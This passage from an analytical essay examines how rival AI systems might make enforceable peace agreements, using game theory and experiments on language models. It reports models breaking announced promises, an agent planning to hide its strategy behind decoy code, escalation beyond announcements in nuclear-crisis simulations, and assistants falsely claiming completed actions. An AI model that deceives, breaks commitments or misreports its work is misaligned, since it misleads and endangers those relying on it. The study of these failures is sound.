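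The parties could also limit the shift in power itself. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows, in a model without private information, that shifts in power never cause war if countries can negotiate over the sources of their power, for example by creating a demilitarised zone or abandoning an arms programme. A could promise not to build weapons that would raise its chance of winning above 75 percent, the point at which it would start to prefer war. But B would have to check that A kept this promise, and an AI can also become stronger by improving its own software, which is harder to see from outside than a new tank factory.

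### Putting a deposit in escrow

A *smart contract* is a program that holds deposits and releases them according to fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single party can alter it. *The Agent Economy* (2026) recommends such contracts for AI agents because nobody can sue an agent. One agent deposits a payment, another submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the program pays the second agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, also makes each agent put up collateral that it can lose for misbehaving.

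A and B could each deposit something valuable and forfeit it if they break the result. The deposit has to exceed the difference between what war is worth to a party and what the result leaves it:

| Party and result | Odds stay at 60/40 | A's chance rises to 80% | Any change in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A has 60 | none | 5 | 25 |
| B has 40 | none | none | 45 |
| A has lost a lottery | 45 | 65 | 85 |
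| B has lost a lottery | 25 | 5 | 85 |

(The last column covers a party that becomes certain to win but still loses 15 in the war.)

A and B have to make these deposits before the odds change. Suppose A has deposited 10 and its chance of winning rises to 90 percent, so that war is worth 75 to it. If the contract then requires A to deposit another 6, A will fight, because it would average 65 by forfeiting the 10 and fighting but keep only 60 by complying.

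The contract also has to hold the deposits for as long as the deal lasts, which is expensive. If A could earn 5 percent a year on the money elsewhere, a deposit of 85 costs it 4.25 a year. In less than four years, the lost earnings use up the 15 that A gained by avoiding a war. With a deposit of 25, that would take twelve years, which is another reason to prefer a division to a lottery.

### Experiments with binding contracts

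*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) reports an early test of contracts between learning agents. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward from one agent to another depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, they play the game with the changed rewards. In the paper's Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, an agent that defects transfers a reward of 1.5 to the other, which makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does.

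The same kind of fine would work in the surprise-attack example. A side that attacks would pay the fine to the other, and the payments would cancel if both attacked. With a fine above 5, neither side gains by attacking one that honours the division. With a fine above 20, honouring the division is better even if the other side attacks, because the side that honours it receives the fine.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if contracts can depend on enough detail and every agent can see the whole state of the game, self-interested agents always reach the best result for the group. But the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire gain. If A proposed the contract in the running example, it would take 75 and leave B with 25. The guarantee fails if more than one agent can make proposals, so A and B would first have to settle who proposes.

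They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In one game, Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river, and a contract can pay the cleaner for each piece of waste removed. Standard training with contracts worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did badly in the larger versions of Cleanup. Another method first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let them choose one. In the three more complex games, this method did at least as well as a single controller running all the agents, except in a two-agent game with so much space that the agents hardly got in each other's way.

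Language models can write such contracts. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, released in 2024 and 2025, in four games where each player gains by defecting. The models proposed contracts, voted on them and decided whether to accept the winning contract. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), they averaged 0.80 with contracts and 0.07 without any such arrangement. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did.

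Both studies give encouraging results about finding a contract, but they don't test enforcement, which matters most to A and B. The software changes the agents' scores automatically, so an agent can't refuse to comply the way a real loser with an army can.

### What a smart contract can't reach

A ledger directly records its own transactions, but not whether A's army has left a disputed valley. An outside source, which programmers call an *oracle*, has to supply that information. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes an AI judge for this role, which would compare an agent's actions with the contract's terms and return a pass or a fail.

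Suppose the judge misses one breach in ten and convicts an innocent party one time in ten. A loses its deposit 90 percent of the time if it cheats and 10 percent of the time if it is honest, so the deterrent is only 80 percent of the deposit. To make A accept losing a lottery at the original odds, the deposit has to rise from 45 to a little over 56. An honest party that is wrongly convicted also loses its reason to keep complying. If the contract pays forfeited deposits to the other side, B gains by framing A, so destroying the deposits may be safer.

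A penalty may also fail to deter A if A can take back its deposit by winning the war. Suppose A's chance of winning has risen to 80 percent. Because A would lose the deposit only if it lost the war, the deposit has to exceed 25 instead of 5 to protect the 60/40 division. Victory may also be worth much more to A than the disputed resource, because A could seize everything B owns and never have to face B again. If victory were worth 1,000 to A, war would be worth 785. Even if A couldn't take back its deposit, it would then have to deposit more than 725 to guarantee a deal over a resource worth 100, which may be more than it owns.

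It would be better to stop A from attacking in the first place. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system for this called the Airlock, a sealed environment in which an agent works. The agent can act on the outside world only through the Airlock, and must submit a mathematical proof that each action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

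In one example, a travel agency's AI agent arranges a family's holiday. The Airlock holds the family's passport and a 300-euro payment. If a fraudulent email persuades the agent to send the passport to a stranger, the agent can't prove that the stranger is an approved recipient, so the Airlock doesn't release it. Once the agent proves that it has booked the hotels and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family.

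Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's conditions hold whatever the agent wants. The parties still have to trust the Airlock's software, its proof checker and its descriptions of what each action does. As with weapons that obey only an attested program, the Airlock could prevent a war only if it controlled every weapon, including any built later. An AI that accepted this would have given up independent control of its army, and it might then consider merging with its rival.

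### Building a joint successor

A comment in the 2017 LessWrong discussion describes how two AIs might merge:

1. They bargain over the design of a joint AI.
2. They build it in a place that both can monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both originals shut down, and the new AI pursues their combined goals.

This would remove the problem of shifting power, because A would no longer have its own army that could outgrow B's. The simulated war could still be used to decide how much weight the new AI gives to each side's goals.

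#### Combining two sets of goals

The simplest way to merge two utility functions is to take a weighted sum of the values they give each outcome. Suppose the disputed resource consists of 50 mines and 50 farms. A values each mine at 1.5 and each farm at 0.5, while B values each mine at 0.5 and each farm at 1.5, so the whole resource is worth 100 to either side. A successor that maximises the weighted sum gives each mine and farm to whichever side has the higher weighted value for it:

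| Arrangement | Worth to A | Worth to B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gets 60% of the mines and 60% of the farms | 60 | 40 |
| Successor with equal weights | 75 | 75 |
| Successor with 60/40 weights | 75 | 75 |
| Successor with 80/20 weights | 100 | 0 |

With equal weights, A gets all the mines and B gets all the farms, which both prefer to the proportional division. But the shares don't have to match the weights, and once A's weight passes 75 percent, the successor gives A everything. If A and B value every mine and farm equally, this happens as soon as A's weight passes 50 percent. They can avoid this by having the successor maximise a product instead, such as A's share to the power 0.6 times B's share to the power 0.4, which gives a 60/40 division.

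One person in the discussion objected that there is no way to combine utility functions. Their scales are arbitrary. If A multiplies all its utilities by ten, its own choices stay the same, but a successor that weights both functions equally would give A all the farms as well. A and B therefore have to agree on a common scale, for example by counting total defeat as 0 and full control of the resource as 1 for each side. Either could still lie about how much it values farms compared with mines.

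Leskelä suggests that such mergers might be reliable for transparent agents whose goals can be written in a compact mathematical form. Systems trained like today's neural networks may not have such goals.

#### Transferring the resources

The commenter thought the AIs could design the process so that any deviation would help the other side. That depends on how soon the successor can use what it receives.

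Suppose A and B are equally strong, with 100 units of forces each, and each expects 50 from the merger. A side's chance of winning is its share of all the forces in the fight. If A hands over everything at once and the successor isn't working yet, B is certain to win a war, which is worth 85 to it. Suppose instead that they take turns handing over 10 units, starting with A. After A's first transfer, B's chance of winning is 53 percent, and war is worth only 38 to it. But near the end, when A goes down to 10 units and B still has 20, B's chance is 67 percent and war is worth about 52, so B attacks because it expects only 50 from the merger. They can prevent this by making the transfers smaller as they go.

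If the successor can use the forces immediately and defends whichever side keeps the agreement, B's chance of winning never rises above 50 percent. When A has 10 units left and B has 20, the successor has 170, and B's chance is only 10 percent. In this case, the comment is right that cheating helps the other side.

Handing over a small asset can sharply change the odds of winning a war. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which one side gives up territory bit by bit, strengthening its rival each time. The two sides never fight as long as each concession changes the odds only slightly, but a sudden jump, such as from the loss of a mountain pass, can start a war. For an AI, the equivalent might be handing over the access codes to its satellites. Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If war destroys 30 percent, a jump must be at least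 43 percentage points to make war certain. A and B could keep the jumps small by handing over such assets at the same time.

#### Shutting down the originals

A commenter in the discussion pointed out that one AI could cheat when both are supposed to shut down. If A stops on time and B doesn't, B has no rival left to watch it. This matters less if the successor already controls all the forces, since B then has nothing to attack with. The successor could also shut down both originals itself.

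But B may have kept a hidden reserve or planted a flaw in the successor that only B knows how to use. Before the shutdown, A could look for such tricks and respond to them. Afterwards, A has to rely on the successor, which may not notice a flaw in itself. Both AIs watched the successor being built, but as noted earlier, it is hard to predict what a complex program will do.

There is some evidence that language models will hand over a decision when it benefits them. Tewolde and colleagues also let their models delegate to a mediator, which acted for all who delegated and followed a plan that every model knew in advance. This raised the average score to 0.70, and to 1.00 when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. But delegating one move in a game is a much smaller step than giving up an army for good, and two of the six models often failed to do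 even that.

### Asking a more capable arbiter

Two AIs that want to stay separate could build a third system to check their promises. In Leskelä's proposal, this arbiter is far more capable than either of them, so it can understand them even if they can't understand each other. It verifies commitments but doesn't punish anyone for breaking them. Leskelä expects agents with unusual preferences would accept such an arbiter more readily than a ruler with the power to enforce laws. The AIs might also forbid it to verify threats, so nobody could use it for extortion.

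If several agents of similar ability build the arbiter together, each can be fairly sure that no other has secretly biased it. Building it together gives less protection against a mistake that they all overlook. The arbiter would be too complex for any of them to inspect fully, and its ability to detect their deception could also make it good at deceiving them.

Building the arbiter would take a lot of resources. Nobody knows how much more capable it would have to be than the agents it checks, and it would have to keep improving as they do. Each war avoided leaves A and B better off by 30 in total, so an arbiter that takes 300 to build is worthwhile only if it prevents more than ten such wars. Leskelä thinks the agents might need it only during an unstable early period. Once they have made their most valuable commitments, there may be few conflicts left to prevent.

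Another possibility, which takes fewer resources, is a chain of agents that already trust each other. Suppose A can understand C because they share many components, and C trusts B because of their long history. C can then vouch for each to the other. Trust weakens with each link, however. In the surprise-attack example, a side needs to be at least 57 percent sure that the other will comply. If each link is 90 percent reliable and the errors are independent, the chain can have at most five links. C may also want payment. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a formula for dividing gains among parties that can communicate only through a network. If A and B save 30 by dealing through C, the formula gives each of the three 10.

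The arbiter also has to ask about the future. If it confirms only that A now intends to comply, A may still break the deal when its chance of winning reaches 80 percent, so B needs to know what A would do at those odds.

### Losing a good name

Since the arbiter doesn't punish anyone, somebody else has to punish a breach. Other agents could do this by refusing to deal with a party that has broken its word. *AgentCity* (2026), another design for an economy of agents, records each agent's reputation on a shared ledger and uses that reputation to decide who may take part in the market.

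Suppose A expects further disputes like this one, and in each of them a good reputation saves it 15 by making a peaceful settlement possible. If there is always an 80 percent chance of another dispute, A expects four more on average, so its reputation is worth 60. A accepts losing the lottery only if the penalty for refusing is above 45, so losing its reputation is a large enough penalty. If the chance of another dispute falls below 75 percent, A's reputation is worth less than 45 and no longer deters it from refusing.

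Higher stakes weaken the incentive in two ways. If the current dispute is ten times as large and the later ones stay the same, A gains 450 by fighting after losing the lottery and still has only 60 to lose. And, as Leskelä points out, agents competing for very high stakes expect fewer future interactions, because one of them may wipe out the others. If A thinks there is only a 30 percent chance of another dispute after each one, its reputation is worth about 6.

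Current language models may also be bad at using reputations. Tewolde and colleagues gave models an 80 percent chance of another round, which in theory was enough to sustain full cooperation. The models scored 0.59 when they kept the same partner, but only 0.32 when they changed partners every round and could see each new partner's record. The score fell to 0.23 when they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record.

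## Experiments on whether people and language models honour unenforced results

If no deposit, arbiter or reputation is strong enough to deter the loser of an outcome procedure from fighting, the theory so far predicts a war. People sometimes keep the peace anyway. In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013) tested whether players would accept a coin toss whose result nobody enforced.

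Pairs of participants competed for a prize of 100 francs, a laboratory currency. A computer tossed a coin, and both players then chose whether to accept the result. If both accepted, the winner of the toss took the prize. If either refused, they fought for it by buying lottery tickets at one franc each, and neither got back what they had spent. A player who bought 30 tickets against the other's 20 had a 60 percent chance of winning.

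In the equilibrium of this contest, each player spends 25 and expects to get ½ × 100 − 25 = 25. The loser of the toss therefore gets nothing by agreeing and 25 on average by refusing, so a player who cares only about the money in that round will never agree after losing. B faces the same choice in the running example after losing a lottery for the whole resource.

In fact, losers agreed more than half the time. The experiment had 198 participants, all students at an American university. They played 30 rounds with the same partner, under one of three versions of the rules:

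| | Compulsory toss | Optional toss, free | Optional toss, costing each player 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 44 | 62 | 92 |
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who agreed | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Tosses that both players accepted | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| Rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average payoff per round | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

(These figures leave out the first four rounds, when behaviour was still settling down, and the last one.)

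The losers who agreed may have been acting out of self-interest rather than generosity. If both players always agree, each averages 50 a round instead of 25. A loser who refuses gains 25 now, but if the partner never agrees again, the loser gives up 25 on average in every later round, so agreeing is the better choice when many rounds remain.

But the participants knew the game would end after the 30th round. In that round, the loser has no later rounds to protect and should refuse to honour the result. If both players expect that, they have nothing to protect in the 29th round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Tewolde and colleagues therefore call it crucial for rational cooperation that players don't know when the repetition ends. The participants either didn't reason that far or didn't expect their partners to. Two AI systems might reason that far and expect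 each other to, so they could honour results less often than the students did.

A war between A and B is most like the final round, because the loser may have no later dealings to protect. Kimbrough and colleagues left that round out of their analysis because behaviour changed near the end. Other cutoffs gave similar results, but an average over more than twenty rounds could hide a collapse in compliance in the last one. The stakes were also tiny. At a hundred francs to the dollar, a loser who agreed gave up about 25 cents.

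Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2015), a later version of the paper, has the same main findings, but it isn't a replication.

### Paying to take part

Charging each player 5 francs for the toss raised the share of losers who agreed to the result from 61 to 78 percent, but it also put most pairs off using the toss. Pairs tossed the coin in 26 percent of rounds, and both players accepted the result in 76 percent of those, so they settled only 20 percent of all rounds. Overall, the fee made contests more common.

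Kimbrough and colleagues think the fee may have raised the rate of agreement by working as a signal. A player who pays shows the partner an intention to cooperate, and players with no such intention are less likely to pay. The researchers think this more likely than that some players agreed so their 5 francs wouldn't go to waste, though they can't rule that out. Losers agreed about as often when the toss was compulsory as when it was optional and free, so the higher rate probably doesn't come from people seeing a procedure as more legitimate when they chose it themselves. Fear of revenge also seems an unlikely explanation, because winners whose partners refused didn't spend noticeably more in the contest that followed.

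Selection alone could produce these figures, because pairs that would have agreed anyway had the most reason to pay. Pairs settled 54 percent of rounds when the toss was compulsory and free, so the 20 percent they settled with the fee could all be agreements they would have reached without it.

In a single dispute, charging A and B an entry fee for the same reason would deter honest players before cheats. Suppose a cheat agrees after winning the toss and fights after losing it. Against an honest partner, the cheat averages ½ × 100 + ½ × 25 = 62.5, which is 37.5 more than a contest is worth. An honest player gains only 25 from the toss, so a lower fee is enough to deter them. The gap is wider in the running example, where a lottery is worth 15 more than war to an honest A and 33 more to an A that secretly plans to fight if it loses. In the experiment, a cheat's partner could find out within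 a few rounds and stop agreeing, but A and B may have only one war to settle.

In the version with a fee, five pairs found another way to avoid wasting money. They never used the toss in the rounds analysed and fought every time, but each player spent less than 5 francs a round on average. Each pair earned more than 90 francs a round in total, which is more than they could have earned by paying for the toss and always agreeing. Kimbrough and colleagues suspect that the fee gave them a focal point for low spending. This amounts to an unwritten agreement to fight a small war, and it held without enforcement, though again between partners who expected to meet many times.

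### Can language models read a treaty program?

A and B could submit programs instead of relying on each other's goodwill, but each would then have to understand what the other's program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict from the code alone whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates.

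To check that the models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. This made only a small difference to most of the stronger models:

| Model | Correct, original code | Correct, meaningless names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
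| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 73.9% |

All of these models reasoned before answering, either by design or because the prompt told them to. When Mistral Small had to answer without reasoning first, it got only 40.2 percent right on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

Suppose B reads A's program with 88 percent accuracy, half of all such programs are treacherous, and errors are equally common in both directions. If B concludes that A will cooperate, it is right 88 percent of the time. That is far more than the 57 percent B needed in the surprise-attack example, and just short of the 89 percent it needed when an attack would leave it with −100. (The accuracy scores may flatter the models. If most of the 239 programs cooperate, a reader can do well by always answering yes.)

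This test is easier than B's real task in two ways. First, the 239 programs were written to win a game, not to fool a reader. Second, a program counts as cooperative if it behaves well towards a harmless partner for ten rounds, even if it would attack in the eleventh, whereas B needs to know what A's program does after losing a simulated war.

Duclaux and colleagues wrote some of their proofs about how programs play each other themselves, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced others in Lean, a proof-checking language that rejects proofs containing mistakes. A and B could similarly let a model search for a proof that a treaty program will comply and then check the proof themselves, so they wouldn't have to trust the model's judgement. The program would still have to be small enough to have such a proof, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether programs written by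 language models could meet that requirement.

### How models play when they write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi K2 write its own programs. These played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

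Each experiment had ten runs of ten matches. Before each match, an agent could study the program its opponent had used in the previous match, and its own new program could read the opponent's current code during play. The prompt gave each agent one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that helped.

The agents told to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. Those told to cooperate lost a moderate number of points to the deceivers and the plain score-maximisers. In simulated populations where successful agents became more common, the score-maximisers took over the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

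These matches provide only limited evidence about treaties between programs, because the programs inspected each other's code mostly in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents instead studied their opponents between matches, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple versions of tit for tat. So the models were mostly relying on repeated play, as the students had done with the coin toss. A and B can't rely on repeated play before a single war.

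B might face an agent that disguises what its program does, as one agent tried to do in the Coin Game. Its written plan was to simulate the opponent's next move while making the code look like a simple rule that heads for the nearest coin. To mislead anyone who read the code, it planned to add a decoy function, use harmless-sounding names and avoid any mention of looking ahead. The attempt was clumsy. The finished program left out the decoy, and the loop that simulates the opponent's reply is fairly easy to find. Still, the researchers could read the plan and the opponent could not, so B would want A's planning notes as well as its program.

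In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tried to make Tennenholtz's copy-matching idea less fragile by telling DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just identical ones. Two copies of the model each wrote a program without consulting the other, and the programs then played 20 rounds. Over ten runs, they cooperated in 85.5 percent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they did so again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt told the model what kind of program to write and suggested that it start by cooperating, so the result shows that DeepSeek-V3 can write such a program but doesn't show that it would choose to if it could gain by cheating.

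People found this difficult too. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing opponents' code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored the code. In the paper's own game, each player instead writes its strategy in ordinary prose, and a language model reads and applies it. According to the paper, models that defect when they can't see the other player's policy cooperate conditionally once they can read it. If so, some of the defection in other experiments comes from missing information rather than from the models' preferences.

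Strategies written in prose avoid the problem that two programs can mean the same thing but look different. But A and B would have to agree on which model interprets the text. If A promises to withdraw "after a clear defeat", whether A must withdraw depends on how that model interprets "clear".

### Keeping announcements

Nothing enforces most agreements between today's models. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), models play six games once each. Every agent first publicly announces what it will do, then sees all the announcements and privately chooses an action. Breaking a promise carries no penalty. The paper concludes that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

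The researchers assigned these promises instead of having the models write them, so that they could measure willingness to break a promise separately from skill in making one. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. This isn't obvious, because people often feel less bound by a promise that somebody else made for them, and models may also treat their own words differently. For A and B, the relevant case is a treaty that each has negotiated and signed.

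*From Apology to Action* (2026) lets models write their own messages. In one exchange, Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and both players then did. GPT-5.5 wrote that it wanted to rebuild trust, which also led to mutual cooperation. In another exchange, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. Mistral also proposed cooperation, but both players defected. Because these exchanges were selected, they show that models sometimes cooperate after saying they will or proposing it, and sometimes defect, but not how often they do either.

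In a fifth exchange, Claude failed in a different way, by describing mutual defection as cooperation. If two agents agree to "cooperate" and one of them has the labels reversed, it can break the agreement while believing it has kept it. The other side would see an ordinary betrayal. A treaty about a simulated war has many more terms to confuse than a two-option game.

An agent may also promise something it has no way of doing. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies assistants that offer to do something later although none of their tools would let them. The paper separately counts replies in which the assistant claims to have already done something, such as "Reminder set", when it has only written the words. If an agent has the right tool, the test checks only whether it used the tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

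The agent negotiating for A is in the same position if it doesn't command A's army, so B has to ask what the agent can do before asking whether it is sincere.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, each model publicly announced an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

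Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 50 percent of the time. If B went by these averages, it would trust Claude or GPT-5.2 enough to honour the division in the surprise-attack example, but not Gemini.

Claude's average is misleading, though, because Claude kept its word much less often above the low levels of conflict. At low levels, its actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. At the middle levels, 70 percent of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced, and at the highest levels 60 percent were. So in the situations that mattered most, B could have relied on Claude's word at most 40 percent of the time, well below the 57 percent B needs.

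Payne thinks Claude was building trust on purpose. He may be right, but the passage he quotes as Claude's acknowledgement is weak evidence for it. In it, Claude explains why it is escalating beyond what it expects its *opponent* to do, not beyond what it has announced. Claude might have announced cautious moves and then chosen desperate ones without any such plan. B would suffer equally either way, but a deliberate strategy would be harder to detect in advance, because the agent would try to look trustworthy whenever someone was checking.

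GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models when there was no deadline, but it won six of the eight games that had one and used nuclear weapons in all eight. Payne points out that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Still, GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended disputes poorly predicted what it did when it was about to lose for good. The loser of an outcome procedure also faces a permanent loss as soon as the result arrives.

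The match rate doesn't quite measure how often a model breaks its promises. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a fairly aggressive action on turn 18 and then took a much milder one, which counts as a mismatch although it hurt nobody. On turn 19, it announced a large nuclear campaign and chose exactly that. The simulation then turned the campaign into all-out nuclear war, because it occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, but GPT-5.2's own choice matched its announcement. For a peace treaty, B needs to know how often A does something worse than it promised.

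The accidents would cause trouble for a treaty, because only the side that suffered one knew it was an accident, and to the other side it looked like a deliberate attack. If a breach triggers a penalty or a war, A and B need some way to tell accidents from deliberate attacks.

An outcome procedure works only if the loser gives something up, and another of Payne's results bears more directly on whether models would do so. The models had eight options for giving ground, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and none of them chose one in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 percent of all actions. Models that were losing sometimes fought less hard, but they never gave anything up.

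This doesn't show that the models would refuse to honour a result they had agreed to. Nobody in these games had signed an agreement, and bluffing is a normal part of a crisis. The prompts cast the models as leaders of superpowers, in some scenarios with alliances or a regime at risk if they backed down. A model may have been imitating leaders described in its training data, and a different prompt might have made it more accommodating. But an AI system that negotiates for a state would also have a role and a prompt, and its owner might well write a prompt that discourages concessions. The evidence is also limited because each scenario had only a few games, and companies have since released newer models.

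### Testing a simulated war

Before a model can accept a simulated war in place of a real one, it has to understand why that might be a good idea. DiGiovanni says that researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, the family of schemes that includes simulated conflict, even when given plenty of context. DiGiovanni calls this evidence anecdotal, gives no scores or list of models, and adds that models do help with some of the conceptual work.

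The centre plans to test whether models recommend commitments that rule out a safe Pareto improvement later, misdescribe what such an improvement does, or make a high-stakes commitment without first looking for alternatives. The researchers want to start with conversations, move on to agents that negotiate and delegate to other agents, and eventually use simulations such as Payne's Project Kahn. They expect clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and don't know how well the results will apply to future systems.

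None of the experiments described here asked AI agents to accept a simulated war as binding, and it may never have been tried. Existing methods could be combined to test it. Payne's simulation could stand in for the real war, a second simulation could produce the result, and the loser could then choose whether to agree, as the students did after the coin toss.

Such an experiment could test a prediction based on the payoffs in the running example. A model that follows its incentives should comply after a 60/40 division but, unless there is a penalty, break the agreement after losing a lottery for the whole resource. If models complied equally often in both cases, they would be responding to something other than the payoffs, perhaps a habit of keeping agreements or a guess about what the researchers wanted. B would have to find out which before relying on their compliance.

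B would need to see the model lose about 300 wars without a breach to be reasonably sure that its breach rate was below 1 percent. A model with a true rate of 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of complying 300 times in a row. The result would apply only to situations like those in the test, and a model that recognised the test could comply every time even if it would breach outside the test.

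Even if a model honoured every unenforced result, this would show how it behaves while it is free to do otherwise, and a commitment is supposed to remove that freedom. Researchers could study the difference by having each model submit a program before the simulated war and letting only half of the models replace theirs after seeing the result. If the losing models that can replace their programs usually do, then peace in the other half comes from the ban on replacement rather than the models' good faith.

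*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) already contains part of this design. Its agents can make deals they are free to break, and in some versions they can also negotiate contracts about their future actions before play begins. A language model acting as judge turns their agreement into a structured contract. Another version keeps the agreement in ordinary language to test whether vague wording makes it harder to enforce. Researchers could run the same comparison on a treaty about a simulated war, with the loser's army still in the game when the contract has to be carried out.
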